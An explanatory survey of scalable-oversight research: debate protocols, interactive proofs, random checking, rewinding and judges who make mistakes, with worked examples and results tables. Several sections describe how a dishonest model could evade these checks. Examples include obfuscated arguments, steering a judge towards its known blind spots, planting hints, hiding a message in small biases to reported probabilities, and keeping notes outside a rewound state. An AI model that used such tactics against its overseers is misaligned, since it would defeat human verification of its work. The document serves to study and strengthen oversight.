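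∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

This is a semantic game in which H decides the last fact. A standard theorem shows that every question in PSPACE takes this form for some H, if the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question. A can therefore win exactly when the answer is "yes". Debate of this kind cannot decide questions outside PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory could play through every possible debate one after another.

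A debate about counting primes shows how little the judge has to do. Suppose A claims that there are 78,499 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. A must also say how many lie in each half of the range. The two figures must add up to 78,499, so at least one of them is wrong. A gives 41,538 for the lower half, which is right, and 36,961 for the upper half, which is one too many. B points to the upper half, and A must split that count in the same way. After at most 20 rounds, they disagree about whether one particular number is prime. The judge checks the sums and tests that number.

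B chose the half every time. A judge who chose halves at random would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the right number.

Irving and colleagues also hold the debaters to a single line of argument. In their holiday example, A proposes Alaska and B proposes Bali. A then says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and B replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If A had switched to Hawaii instead of attacking Bali, A should have lost, because Bali had already beaten Alaska. The debate stops when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels sure, because a judge who felt sure after hearing "Bali" would never have learned about the passport.

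Irving and colleagues call the PSPACE result an analogy and do not expect any trainable system to solve every problem in PSPACE. Their case for debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they treat as an empirical question. The prime-counting debate also requires B to know the correct count for every range that A mentions.

### From PSPACE to NEXP by questioning copies

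In the second half of 2019, researchers at OpenAI tested debate with people arguing about physics puzzles. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports that dishonest debaters avoided scrutiny by ignoring questions, pretending not to understand them or asking new ones to gain control of the conversation. In response, the researchers made each round about one sub-claim from the round before. The dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous wording, as A did with "the building" in the insurer's letter.

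Barnes and colleagues responded with the remedy from section 5, in which B asks a separate copy of A what the disputed words mean. Their rules limit the question to 200 characters. The copy is of A as it was when it wrote those words, so A cannot later change their meaning to suit B's challenge without contradicting the copy. This exchange happens outside the main debate, and the judge spends no time on it unless B quotes an answer.

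B may ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. This exposes a debater whose copies answer inconsistently, but it also disadvantages an honest debater who occasionally makes mistakes. If 5% of an honest debater's answers are wrong, B has a 40% chance of getting at least one wrong answer to quote.

Barnes and colleagues say that questioning copies of a debater extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. To see why, suppose A claims to know the result of a long computation and has to say what the computer's memory contains at the halfway point. For a problem in PSPACE, A can write out the whole memory for the judge, so A is committed to it before B picks a half to challenge. If the memory is too large to write out, A can only describe it loosely, and can later fill in the details to suit whichever half B picked.

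B can ask a copy of A for any single bit of the memory at the halfway point. The copy doesn't know which half B will challenge, so A has to settle every bit in advance to be sure of staying consistent. This commits A to an exponentially long record that nobody has written down. The debaters can narrow their disagreement to one step of that record, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read.

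Barnes and Christiano write in *Debate update* that they hoped this meant debate could, in practice, reward the honest debater whenever there is an argument for the right answer with steps a person can each understand, even if the argument is exponentially long. But the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can keep such an argument in mind and find any flaw in it.

### The single-step challenge

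The judge in these protocols still has to follow the whole debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask how much of it the judge needs to read. Their measure, *Debate Query Complexity*, is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, counting both the debate and the input, to be sure of the right verdict when the honest debater plays well.

They represent the question as a circuit made of *gates*, each of which takes two bits and produces one. An AND gate produces 1 only if both inputs are 1. The claim about the permit needs 15 AND gates. Eight combine the 16 conditions in pairs, four combine those eight results, two combine the next four, and the last gives the verdict. Debater A writes down the output of every gate. B names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads B's choice, A's output for that gate and the gate's two inputs.

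In the faulty application, conditions 11 and 12 feed into the sixth gate, which should produce 0. A needs a final output of 1, so A has to write a wrong output for at least one gate. If A writes 1 for the sixth gate, B names that gate, and the judge looks up the two conditions and sees that the output should be 0. If A writes the correct output for the sixth gate and a wrong one for a later gate, B names the later gate. The judge can then reject the claim without opening the file, because the output A wrote for that gate doesn't follow from the inputs A wrote.

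B's choice of one of 15 gates takes 4 bits and the check takes 3, so the judge reads 7 bits in all. In general, the judge reads at most log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits. For a circuit with about a million gates, that is 20 + 3 = 23 bits.

For the permit, the judge reads slightly fewer bits in the semantic game than in the single-step challenge. B picks one side of the last gate, then one side of the gate before it, and after four choices arrives at condition 11, which the judge checks. The judge reads 5 bits in total. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a game like this works for any circuit, with the judge reading one bit for each layer of gates and one for the input at the end. But a circuit with a million gates could be a thousand layers deep. The judge would then have to read 1,001 bits in the semantic game, compared with 23 in the single-step challenge.

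No protocol could do much better than this. If a judge reads ℓ bits, deciding after each one what to read next, the verdict can depend on at most 2^ℓ different bits. So if each of the 16 conditions could affect the verdict, the judge has to read at least 4 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that letting the judge make random choices saves at most a few bits.

Their main theorem applies the same trick to the judge's own reasoning. In an ordinary debate, the judge reads everything and then works out who has won. Debater A can write out this working as well, and B can name a mistake in it, so the judge only has to check one gate of a calculation that the judge would otherwise have done in full. It follows that any question that a debate of polynomial length can settle needs only O(log n) bits, a number that grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length n. The converse also holds,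 which gives

PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }.

Here f is the yes-or-no question, and "/poly" means that the judge may use polynomial-length advice that depends only on the length of the input.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound on the number of queries depends on the size of the circuit. They give a figure of around 20 queries for a million-bit input, however hard the problem is, but this is too low for many problems. If the judge's computation takes n³ gates, the bound for that input is 63 queries, which is still very few.

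The theorem assumes that the debaters are all-powerful, that everyone knows the circuit, and that the judge reads each bit correctly. It also counts only the judge's effort, although for a circuit with a million gates, A has to write a million entries and B has to find the wrong one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for debaters of limited power, and whether debates between real language models are as efficient.

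### Errors that nobody can find

Sometimes A can't write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument may be short in a form an AI system can judge but far too long to write in a form people can judge. The debaters then have to spell out only the part in dispute, as in the prime-counting debate. This works only if B knows which part is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often prevent this with an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false and that the argument must contain an error, but neither knows where the error is.

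Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. B can show with a standard test that the number is not prime. A argues that it has no smaller factors because there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one of these statements is false. If B could reliably tell which one in this round and every later round, B could find the factors. If neither debater can factor the number, B has to guess, and will almost certainly end up challenging a true statement.

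The judge may be unable to tell an obfuscated argument from an honest one that a dishonest opponent is attacking. In both cases the argument is long, and one debater insists that it contains an error but can't say where. Every step that the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, but almost every step of an obfuscated argument is correct too.

Barnes and Christiano do not expect this example to defeat debate, because B might persuade the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They were worried because they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. To defend a wrong answer, A looks for a sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true anyway. A asserts it, then supports it with another sub-claim chosen in the same way. After enough repetitions,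 A is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything, and A doesn't need to know which.

Suppose a different permit requires a roof to bear a certain weight of snow, and A uses 4,096 linked calculations to argue that the roof can. B adds up the forces and finds that they don't balance, so at least one calculation must be wrong. If there is a single error and B has to guess which half contains it at each of 12 halvings, B will find it in one debate out of 4,096 on average.

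Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. This holds if the argument is short, or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many flaws. In complexity terms, if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the class of questions that debate can settle shrinks from NEXP to MA, the class whose "yes" answers a judge can verify from one written proof with the help of coin tosses and without an opponent.

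The doubly-efficient debate that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2023 avoids obfuscation by making A write out the complete argument. B can then check each step to find the wrong one. This only helps when the argument is short enough to write out.

### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025 the same three researchers proposed a protocol in which B doesn't have to find the flaw. A revised version, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, sets out the rules. A is the *prover*, who breaks the claim into sub-claims. B is the *estimator*, who only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

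1. A says whether the main claim is true, and B gives a probability that it is. The protocol draws "true" or "false" at random with B's probability, and A earns a small reward if the draw agrees with A's answer.
2. A says whether B's probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. B gives a probability for every combination of answers to the sub-claims.
4. The protocol draws one combination from B's probabilities and works out what it implies for the claim. A gains if the result differs from B's earlier probability in the direction that A predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
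5. A picks one sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. At the last level, the judge's own verdict replaces the random draw.

The game is zero-sum, and the stakes rise with each round. The prover, A, picks the path through the argument, whereas the opponent picked it in the earlier protocols. But A gains only by showing that B's probabilities are wrong.

Suppose A's argument has 16 sub-claims, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. B says that the main claim is certainly false and that each sub-claim has a 15/16 probability of being true. These figures are consistent, because one false sub-claim is enough to make the main claim false. A's best remaining option is to pick a sub-claim and say that 15/16 is too low. A gains 1/16 if the judge finds the sub-claim true, which happens 15 times out of 16, and loses 15/16 if the judge finds it false. On average A gains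 nothing, so the obfuscation does not help A.

But B can give the same figures when the main claim is true. Suppose all 16 sub-claims hold and A knows it. If A again picks one and says that 15/16 is too low, A gains only 1/16. So if every part of a correct argument is essential, A earns little more with the correct argument than with an obfuscated one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if the main verdict changes with probability at most ρε whenever each sub-claim has probability at most ε of being wrong. They give the example of a drug that counts as effective if most studies support it. Suppose 40 of 60 studies support the drug. The claim fails only if at least ten of the 40 are wrong. To deny the claim outright, B has to give the supporting studies an average probability of at least 1/4 of being wrong, and A can gain about that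 much by picking one that is right. Here ρ is 4, compared with 16 for the permit and its 16 conditions.

The protocol guarantees that if A is honest, can answer every sub-claim and has a ρ-stable argument with d levels, A earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever B does. It also guarantees that for any strategy A adopts, some B can limit A's average earnings over many questions to 1/ρ^(d+1) multiplied by the share of questions A answers correctly, plus a small error. B can do this by giving probabilities that A can't distinguish from the truth.

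This B needs more computing power than A, by a factor that grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each level. With all 16 conditions at one level, 2^(3q) is about 280 trillion. If A splits the conditions in half at each of four levels, 2^(3q) is only 64. But ρ is then 2 at every level, which multiplies to 2⁴ = 16 over the four levels, the same as with one level. Splitting the claim therefore does not make it more stable.

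The proof shows only that a suitable B exists. Constructing it would require the true answers, so in practice training would have to find it. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and are now co-authors.

If A can find only unstable arguments for a claim, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prefer this to accepting false claims, and argue that people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends on getting many uncertain judgements exactly right. They suggest future protocols could send mathematical sub-claims to a proof checker such as Lean, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

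### Choosing at random within a debate

In autumn 2026, Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. A breaks the claim into sub-claims and states an answer to each. If B can then show that the argument is too sensitive to errors, A loses immediately. Otherwise, B picks a sub-claim at random, and the debate continues with that one. After d rounds, the judge checks the remaining sub-claim.

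B uses the structure of the argument to calculate the probabilities for the random choice. B gives each sub-claim a weight, making the sum of all the weights as small as possible while ensuring that every set of errors that would reverse the verdict has a total weight of at least 1. This smallest sum is the argument's *fractional block sensitivity*, which is the same quantity as ρ in prover-estimator debate. B picks each sub-claim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If A's main answer is wrong, A's errors have a total weight of at least 1, so B picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ.

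In the drug example, any ten of the 40 supporting studies could reverse the verdict. Each of the 40 therefore gets a weight of 1/10, and ρ is 4. If A is lying about the majority, B can pick one study at random and expose the lie with a probability of at least 1/4, without knowing which studies are flawed. With 11 independent picks, this probability rises above 95%.

For the permit, any single failure reverses the verdict, so each condition gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 16. B's choice is then equivalent to the random draw in section 1, and B has the same 1/16 chance of finding a single fault. Raising that chance to 95% would take 47 attempts, while checking every condition would take only 16. If the protocol sets its limit on ρ below 16, A loses at once, even if the application is sound.

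This new protocol has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. Honest play is each debater's best strategy on every individual claim, whatever the other debater does. In prover-estimator debate, the guarantee against a dishonest A holds only on average over many questions and requires a B adapted to A's strategy. In the new protocol, the honest A still has to find an argument with low sensitivity and know the answers to its sub-claims.

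*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that, for any given argument of this kind, no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, where the debaters can ask for verdicts but can't see how the judge arrives at them. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at each of d levels, it takes on the order of ρ^d queries to find a flaw reliably.

The limit applies to B's queries and the judge's combined, so it is consistent with the single-step challenge, in which the judge checks only one thing. To name condition 11, B must first read enough of the file to know that it fails. The single-step challenge moves the work from the judge to B, and obfuscated arguments are a problem because they require more work than B can do.

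To get past the limit, researchers would have to know exactly how the judge computes an answer instead of treating the judge as a black box. Some classical interactive proofs depend on having this knowledge of the verifier, but nobody has it for a human judge.

### Correct verdicts with a hidden message

A debater might also pursue another aim while helping the judge reach the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, in which a debater can prove that it is with evidence that also suggests the owner neglected its maintenance. In the permit case, B could show that condition 11 fails by quoting the dates of the two policies or an angry letter in which the insurer complains about the applicant. Either quotation leads to the right verdict, but the letter may also affect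 how the judge views the applicant's next application.

The mathematical model uses the version of doubly-efficient debate for computations that involve chance. In each round, A reports the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1. B can stop the debate and challenge a report, and the judge then tests only that report. The protocol has to tolerate small errors because A estimates the probabilities by sampling. A can exploit this tolerance to send a hidden yes-or-no message by adding a small amount Δ to every reported probability to say "yes" or subtracting it to say "no".

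If Δ is below 1/(16d), A wins about as often as with honest reports. Here d is about 150 times K, a number that measures how strongly the computation's result depends on small changes in the individual steps. The share of the message that gets through grows roughly with Δ² times the number of rounds, until the whole message has arrived. If K is 1, Δ has to stay below 1/2,400, so a complete message would take roughly six million rounds. Much less of a message can get through this way in a short debate, but a debater who selects evidence in ordinary language doesn't need such precision.

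As a partial remedy, the CSIRO researchers let B challenge the average error over the last W rounds as well as the error in a single report. They prove that A then wins at most one time in 150 when Δ is at least 1/(d√W), while honest reports win at least three times in five when the claim is true. The window must be longer than 256 rounds to catch any of the distortions that were previously safe for A. A longer window gives the judge more work, and the remedy applies only to errors that lean persistently in one direction. A debater who alternates between flattering and damaging evidence could still mislead the judge about something else.

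The earlier theorems guarantee only that the verdict is correct. If the judge keeps the transcript and uses it for other decisions, the debater's choice of true evidence needs scrutiny too.

### What the judge has to get right

All of these protocols end with a small question, and the proofs assume that the judge answers it correctly. In the PSPACE argument, the judge is an algorithm that makes no mistakes. In prover-estimator debate and the protocol based on sensitivity, a judgement oracle gives the final verdict. The CSIRO researchers' model lets the judge's answers vary randomly but treats their average as the truth. Even if K is 1, the judge would need roughly 20 million independent answers to the disputed question to estimate that average as closely as the proof requires.

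Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because a debater can look for them. Suppose a judge gets ten of a thousand small questions wrong. The judge will be wrong 1% of the time if the question is chosen at random, but may be wrong every time if a dishonest debater knows which ten they are and can steer the debate to one of them. For example, in a sound application, one insurance policy might end at midnight and the next begin at that moment. If B knows that the judge tends to read such dates as a gap, B can name condition 11 and defeat a true claim.

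Barnes and Christiano met a less deliberate version of this problem in their physics debates. When they broke honest arguments down into small claims, the largest disagreement over any final claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge would often have needed at least 99% confidence to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems that prover-estimator debate does not solve. Experiments with model judges have begun to measure how often such small judgements are mistaken.

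## Interactive proof with one model: chance chooses what is checked

Most debate protocols rely on a second model to find flaws in the first model's argument. A judge with only one model can instead choose questions at random. In an *interactive proof*, a single strong model tries to convince a judge whose questions it cannot predict. Adi Shamir proved in the early 1990s that a polynomial-time judge can settle every question in PSPACE this way, with only a tiny chance of accepting a false claim. This is the same class that basic debate reaches with two models.

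### Checking a matrix product

Suppose a strong model multiplies two tables of numbers, the matrices A and B, and claims the product is C. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, the method taught in school takes a billion multiplications. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much faster check in 1977. The judge makes a list t by tossing a coin for each column, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The judge then multiplies B by t, A by the result, and C by t, which takes three million multiplications. A(Bt) always equals Ct if C is the right product, but differs from it at least half the time if C is wrong.

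For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the strong model writes 51 instead of 50. Multiplying C by t adds up the columns for which t has a 1, so there are four possible checks:

| t | A(Bt) | Ct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fail |
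| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fail |

The same reasoning works for tables of any size. Suppose an entry of C is wrong and every coin toss is already decided except the one for that entry's column. Adding that column changes the difference between the two sides, so they can agree for at most one of the two outcomes of the remaining toss. Ten independent lists reduce the chance of missing an error to less than one in a thousand.

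Even if the strong model is far better at mathematics than the judge, that doesn't help it predict a coin toss. But it must write down C before the judge tosses the coins, because a model that knew t would be (1, 0) could put any numbers in the second column of C without being caught.

### Why a single false condition is hard to find

One wrong entry in a million makes at least half of all possible matrix checks fail. One false condition of the permit makes only one check in 16 fail. If k of the 16 conditions are false and the judge draws a condition at random each time, n independent checks all miss with probability (1 − k/16)ⁿ. A judge who never draws the same condition twice needs fewer checks:

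| False conditions | Chance that one check finds a fault | Independent checks for 95% confidence | Different conditions for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | 47 | 16 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 23 | 12 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 11 | 8 |

The number of independent checks the judge needs depends on the share of false conditions. If a quarter of 16,000 conditions are false, 11 checks are still enough. If only one is false, the judge needs about 48,000 checks.

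A deceptive model will therefore tell as few lies as it can to get a false claim accepted. Random checking protects the judge well when the check itself spreads an error widely, as Freivalds' check does, or when the model cannot defend a false claim of that kind without getting many answers wrong.

### Claims that need many false answers

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses random checks for claims that depend on human judgement. Shamir's theorem doesn't cover such claims, because its proof rewrites the whole computation as equations between polynomials, and nobody can do this for a person's verdicts. In the paper's setup, the strong model gives a claimed result for a computation that uses a judgement oracle's answers to many small questions. The oracle may stand for a person or for a database such as the web. The judge knows the steps of the computation but can obtain only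 a few of the oracle's answers.

A computation is *ε-robust* if changing at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the result. When later questions depend on earlier answers, one false answer may change many of the questions that follow. Under this definition, only the false answer counts as a change, and the oracle answers the new questions correctly unless someone changes those answers too.

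The drug from the previous section counts as effective if most of 60 studies support it. If only 20 do, the strong model has to misreport at least 11 studies to claim a majority, and 15 random checks would expose it more than 95% of the time. But if 30 do, a single misreport is enough, and finding it is harder than finding the gap in the insurance. The judge doesn't know in advance how many studies support the drug.

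The judge could get around this by demanding a margin, accepting that most studies support a drug only if the strong model reports at least 42 supporting studies. Any false claim would then require at least 12 misreports, which 14 checks would probably expose. However, the judge would also reject drugs with a narrower majority. A margin isn't possible for the permit, because an application can't meet more than 16 conditions.

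Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects the result from isolated human errors, but it makes a lie about condition 11 harder to catch. If five people assess each condition, the strong model has to misreport three of the 80 answers. That is a smaller share than one out of 16, so the judge would need 79 independent checks instead of 47.

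For robust computations, their most economical protocol works as follows:

1. The strong model runs the whole computation and records every question to the oracle with its answer.
2. It sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of this record. Any later change to the record would no longer match the fingerprint.
3. It proves by a standard cryptographic method that it has a record which matches the fingerprint and leads to the claimed result.
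4. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, and the strong model reveals them.
5. The judge puts these questions to the oracle and rejects the claim if any answer is different.

If the claim is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers are wrong. The chance that 2/ε checks miss all the wrong answers is at most 1/e², or about 14%. With ε = 1/10, the judge needs 20 answers from the oracle, even if the computation used a million.

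The guarantee holds only against a model that can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a protocol without this restriction. For a computation whose oracle queries come in d successive levels, it needs on the order of d/ε oracle answers, ignoring logarithmic factors.

If the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree, one oracle query is enough and the computation need not be robust. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once, so checking a random point almost always reveals a false answer. But the oracle must be able to answer at any point, including points that don't correspond to real questions. A database can be extended to cover these points, but a person's answers hardly can, because the person would have to answer at points between questions such as "Is the road wide enough?" and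 "Does the letter extend the cover?"

### Why no such protocol works for every claim

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) shows that some restriction of this kind is unavoidable. The result concerns computations that query a *random oracle*, whose answers follow no pattern. No protocol with one strong model can verify every computation that makes t queries to the oracle if the judge makes far fewer than t. This holds even if the judge can question the model over many rounds and a dishonest model can make only a limited number of oracle queries.

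Goldwasser and Kalai (2026) explain the obstacle in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*. A dishonest model can change one of the oracle's answers and do the rest of the computation honestly. If the result depends on that answer, the claim is false, but the judge can discover this only by asking the oracle the same question. In the permit case, the strong model treats condition 11 as satisfied and makes no other mistake. The theorem doesn't apply to debate, because an opponent tells the judge which answer to check.

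Goldwasser and Kalai study proofs that the strong model can send in one piece and update as its work continues. For robust computations, the judge can verify such a proof with few oracle queries by keeping secret which answers it will check. They also prove that a short, public procedure that involves no chance can't work for all robust computations with far fewer queries than the computation makes. A dishonest model could work out which answers the judge will look up and tell the truth only about those.

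Their other approach requires the oracle to digitally sign each answer. The strong model can't forge the signatures, so the judge needs neither robustness nor further queries. For example, an insurer could sign a statement of cover for each day of the year. The approach suits databases better than human judgement, because a person would have to answer and sign every query the computation makes.

### Rewinding the model

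Unlike most untrusted informants, an AI model may run on a computer that the judge controls. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this control. The judge saves the model's state just after the model has fixed its record, asks for one entry, then restores the saved state and asks for another. The model can't adapt its answer to the other questions because it doesn't remember them, much like the isolated copies in the three-colour example.

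Rewinding replaces the cryptographic fingerprint, so the guarantee holds even against a model with unlimited computing power. After a one-time preparation, the judge's work depends on 1/ε and the lengths of the input and output, but hardly at all on the size of the computation.

The model also encodes its record so that a faulty step in the calculation affects a large part of the encoding, much as a wrong entry affects half of Freivalds' checks. The encoding can't do this for a false oracle answer, which looks like any other answer until somebody asks the oracle, so the computation still has to be robust. The protocol also fails if the model can store notes for itself somewhere the judge doesn't rewind, such as an external file.

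Guan and colleagues tested how much work the protocol takes on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that names the digit from six pixels and is right 59.4% of the time when the pixels are chosen at random. The judge checked the strong model's claim that the classifier would give a particular digit for most of a large number of random six-pixel views. As the number of views rose from 256 to 67 million, the median number of times the judge consulted the classifier stayed between 74 and 80. Beyond about seven million views, the judge also took less time than it would have needed to count the classifier's answers directly.

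These runs show that the judge can get by with little work, but they provide little evidence about real oversight. The strong models were all honest, and Guan and colleagues chose images for which the majority was clear. They also point out that the judge could have estimated the majority without a strong model by sampling about as many views. The protocol becomes useful when later questions depend on earlier answers, or when the computation does more than count the answers.

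### A judge who makes mistakes

In these protocols, the judge carries out every check correctly. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption and describe each check by three numbers:

- *q* is the highest probability that a false claim passes the check when the judge carries it out correctly. For a random condition of the permit, q = 15/16.
- *c* is the lowest probability that the judge carries out the check correctly.
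- *a* is the lowest probability that an honest strong model gives an adequate answer.

A false claim then passes a check with probability at most q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q). This is the worst case, in which a false claim passes every check the judge gets wrong.

The judge keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄, so checks that are harder for a false claim to pass count for more. If a check fails, the judge rejects the claim and stops. The judge accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable probability of accepting a false claim. If the rounds run out first, the judge rejects the claim, but this doesn't mean that the claim is false.

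Zhang and colleagues' first theorem is that the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, however the strong model adapts its answers. The score is like a gambler's money. When the claim is false, each check multiplies the money by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄, and otherwise the gambler loses everything, so on average the money never grows. A gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The judge can therefore stop at any time without weakening the guarantee. But a score of 20 doesn't mean that the claim is 95% likely to be true, because that also depends on how common false claims are.

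The second theorem concerns true claims. If K passed checks are enough to reach the threshold and the judge has time for them, an honest model gets a true claim accepted with probability at least

a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × a_K c_K.

Suppose the judge of the permit carries out 95% of checks correctly, the strong model always answers adequately, and δ is 5%. The judge then needs 49 passed checks, only two more than a perfect judge. But a sound application is guaranteed only a 0.95⁴⁹, or about 8%, chance of acceptance, because one mistake in 49 checks can get it rejected. In practice, a judge would look again before rejecting an application. That second look would have to be part of the check, with its own error rate.

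The theorems take q, c and a as given. A task's structure often provides q, as the list of 16 conditions does. It is much harder to justify c, because it has to hold after every possible dialogue, including those in which a strong model gives accurate answers but arranges them so that the judge is likely to misread them. An average success rate from past reviews wouldn't be enough, and nobody has yet measured how reliably people carry out checks like these.

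### How long a review should be

More checks make the judge less likely to accept a false claim, but also give a true claim more chances to fail. The limit on false acceptance therefore sets the minimum number of checks, and the limit on false rejection sets the maximum. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a false claim passes a correctly executed check 20% of the time. The judge carries out the first check correctly with probability 98.5%, which falls by 0.1 percentage points with each further check. If the judge may accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones, two to 11 checks meet both limits.

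Sometimes no number of random checks lets the judge reliably reject bad answers and accept good ones. A schedule for ten sessions has 100 requirements, so a random check finds a single conflict with probability 1/100. If the judge gets 90% of checks right, reaching a δ of 5% takes 332 passed checks. In that many checks, the judge would almost certainly find a conflict by mistake in a conflict-free schedule. Checking all 100 requirements once would be shorter, and would settle the matter if the judge made no errors.

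Splitting up a review has another cost, because a judge with a fixed amount of energy has less to spend on each check. Zhang and colleagues model this by making c depend on the judge's effort and expertise and on how much the judge has to keep in mind. They then compare two ways of checking a product of 20 × 20 matrices with the same total effort:

| Method | False claims accepted (at most) | True claims accepted (at least) |
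|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices once | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five of Freivalds' checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

If the judge may accept at most 5% of false claims and must accept at least 90% of true ones, only Freivalds' method meets both targets, and only with five checks. Four would let through too many false claims, and six would reject too many true ones. But Zhang and colleagues chose the figures for mental load themselves. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as they assume, it would meet both targets too. The example shows that small checks can be better for a judge who tires or loses track, but not that they usually are.

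### Following up without losing the guarantee

A judge who only draws conditions at random must ignore every hint in the dialogue, even an evasive answer about the insurance that the judge would want to ask about again. The strong model can plant such hints, as the consultant did with condition 9, so a judge who always followed them would lose the guarantee.

Zhang and colleagues combine random checks with checks the judge chooses. Before each round, the judge fixes a probability λ of drawing a condition at random from the complete list. Otherwise, the judge chooses one itself. Even if the chosen checks never find anything, each round exposes a false claim about the permit with probability at least λ/16. The strong model must not be able to tell which questions are random, or it could answer the two kinds differently.

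Letting the judge follow up means that more checks are needed for the same guarantee. With λ = 1/2 and a perfect judge, it takes 95 passed checks to reach a δ of 5%, instead of 47. In the schedule example, using random checks in only a fifth of the rounds raises the number from 332 to 1,663. The judge may find the fault much sooner through checks it chooses itself, but the theory doesn't count these because nobody has shown how often they would succeed against a strong model that anticipates them.

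This is also the reason for separating clarification from evidence. A check counts as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, however the strong model answers. The question "Why do you think the cover was continuous?" does not qualify, because a fluent model can give a convincing answer whether or not there was a gap. It uses up a round and leaves the score unchanged. But if the model replies that a letter extended the cover of "the building", the judge knows to compare two addresses, and that comparison can expose the fault.

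How much the judge learns from asking "Which document covers 10 March?" depends on how the judge chose the date. If the judge picked it because of something the strong model said, a missing document refutes the claim, but a genuine one proves little about the other days. If the judge picked it at random, the question has at least a 1 in 365 chance of exposing any gap, even of one day, so a pass is weak evidence for the claim.

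The logics of questions have no counterpart to this. In Wiśniewski's terms, a reply the judge has looked up and a reply from a trusted expert are both information-gaining, because the judge has a reason to rely on them. Zhang and colleagues also ask how likely the reply was to differ if the claim were false. If the strong model steered the judge towards condition 4, even a completely reliable reply about that condition adds almost nothing to the case for the permit.

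### Simulations with GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which a smaller or different AI model plays the judge. The strong model answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with a set of claims. The judge can accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest claim, and the strong model may defend its answer or change it. Most of the data come from *Trust but Verify* (2026). Under one version of the instructions in that paper, the judge should challenge by default and target the "most suspicious, weakest, or least-justified" claim.

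In these runs, the judge's suspicions decide what to check, and chance plays no part. There is no running score either, so the simulations don't test the theorems. They do show whether an answer that survives questioning unchanged is more likely to be right. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions, and from Humanity's Last Exam, of which the simulations used 513 questions. The table shows how often the judge accepted the strong model's first answer without any change to it:

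| Test | Strong model and judge | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
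| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

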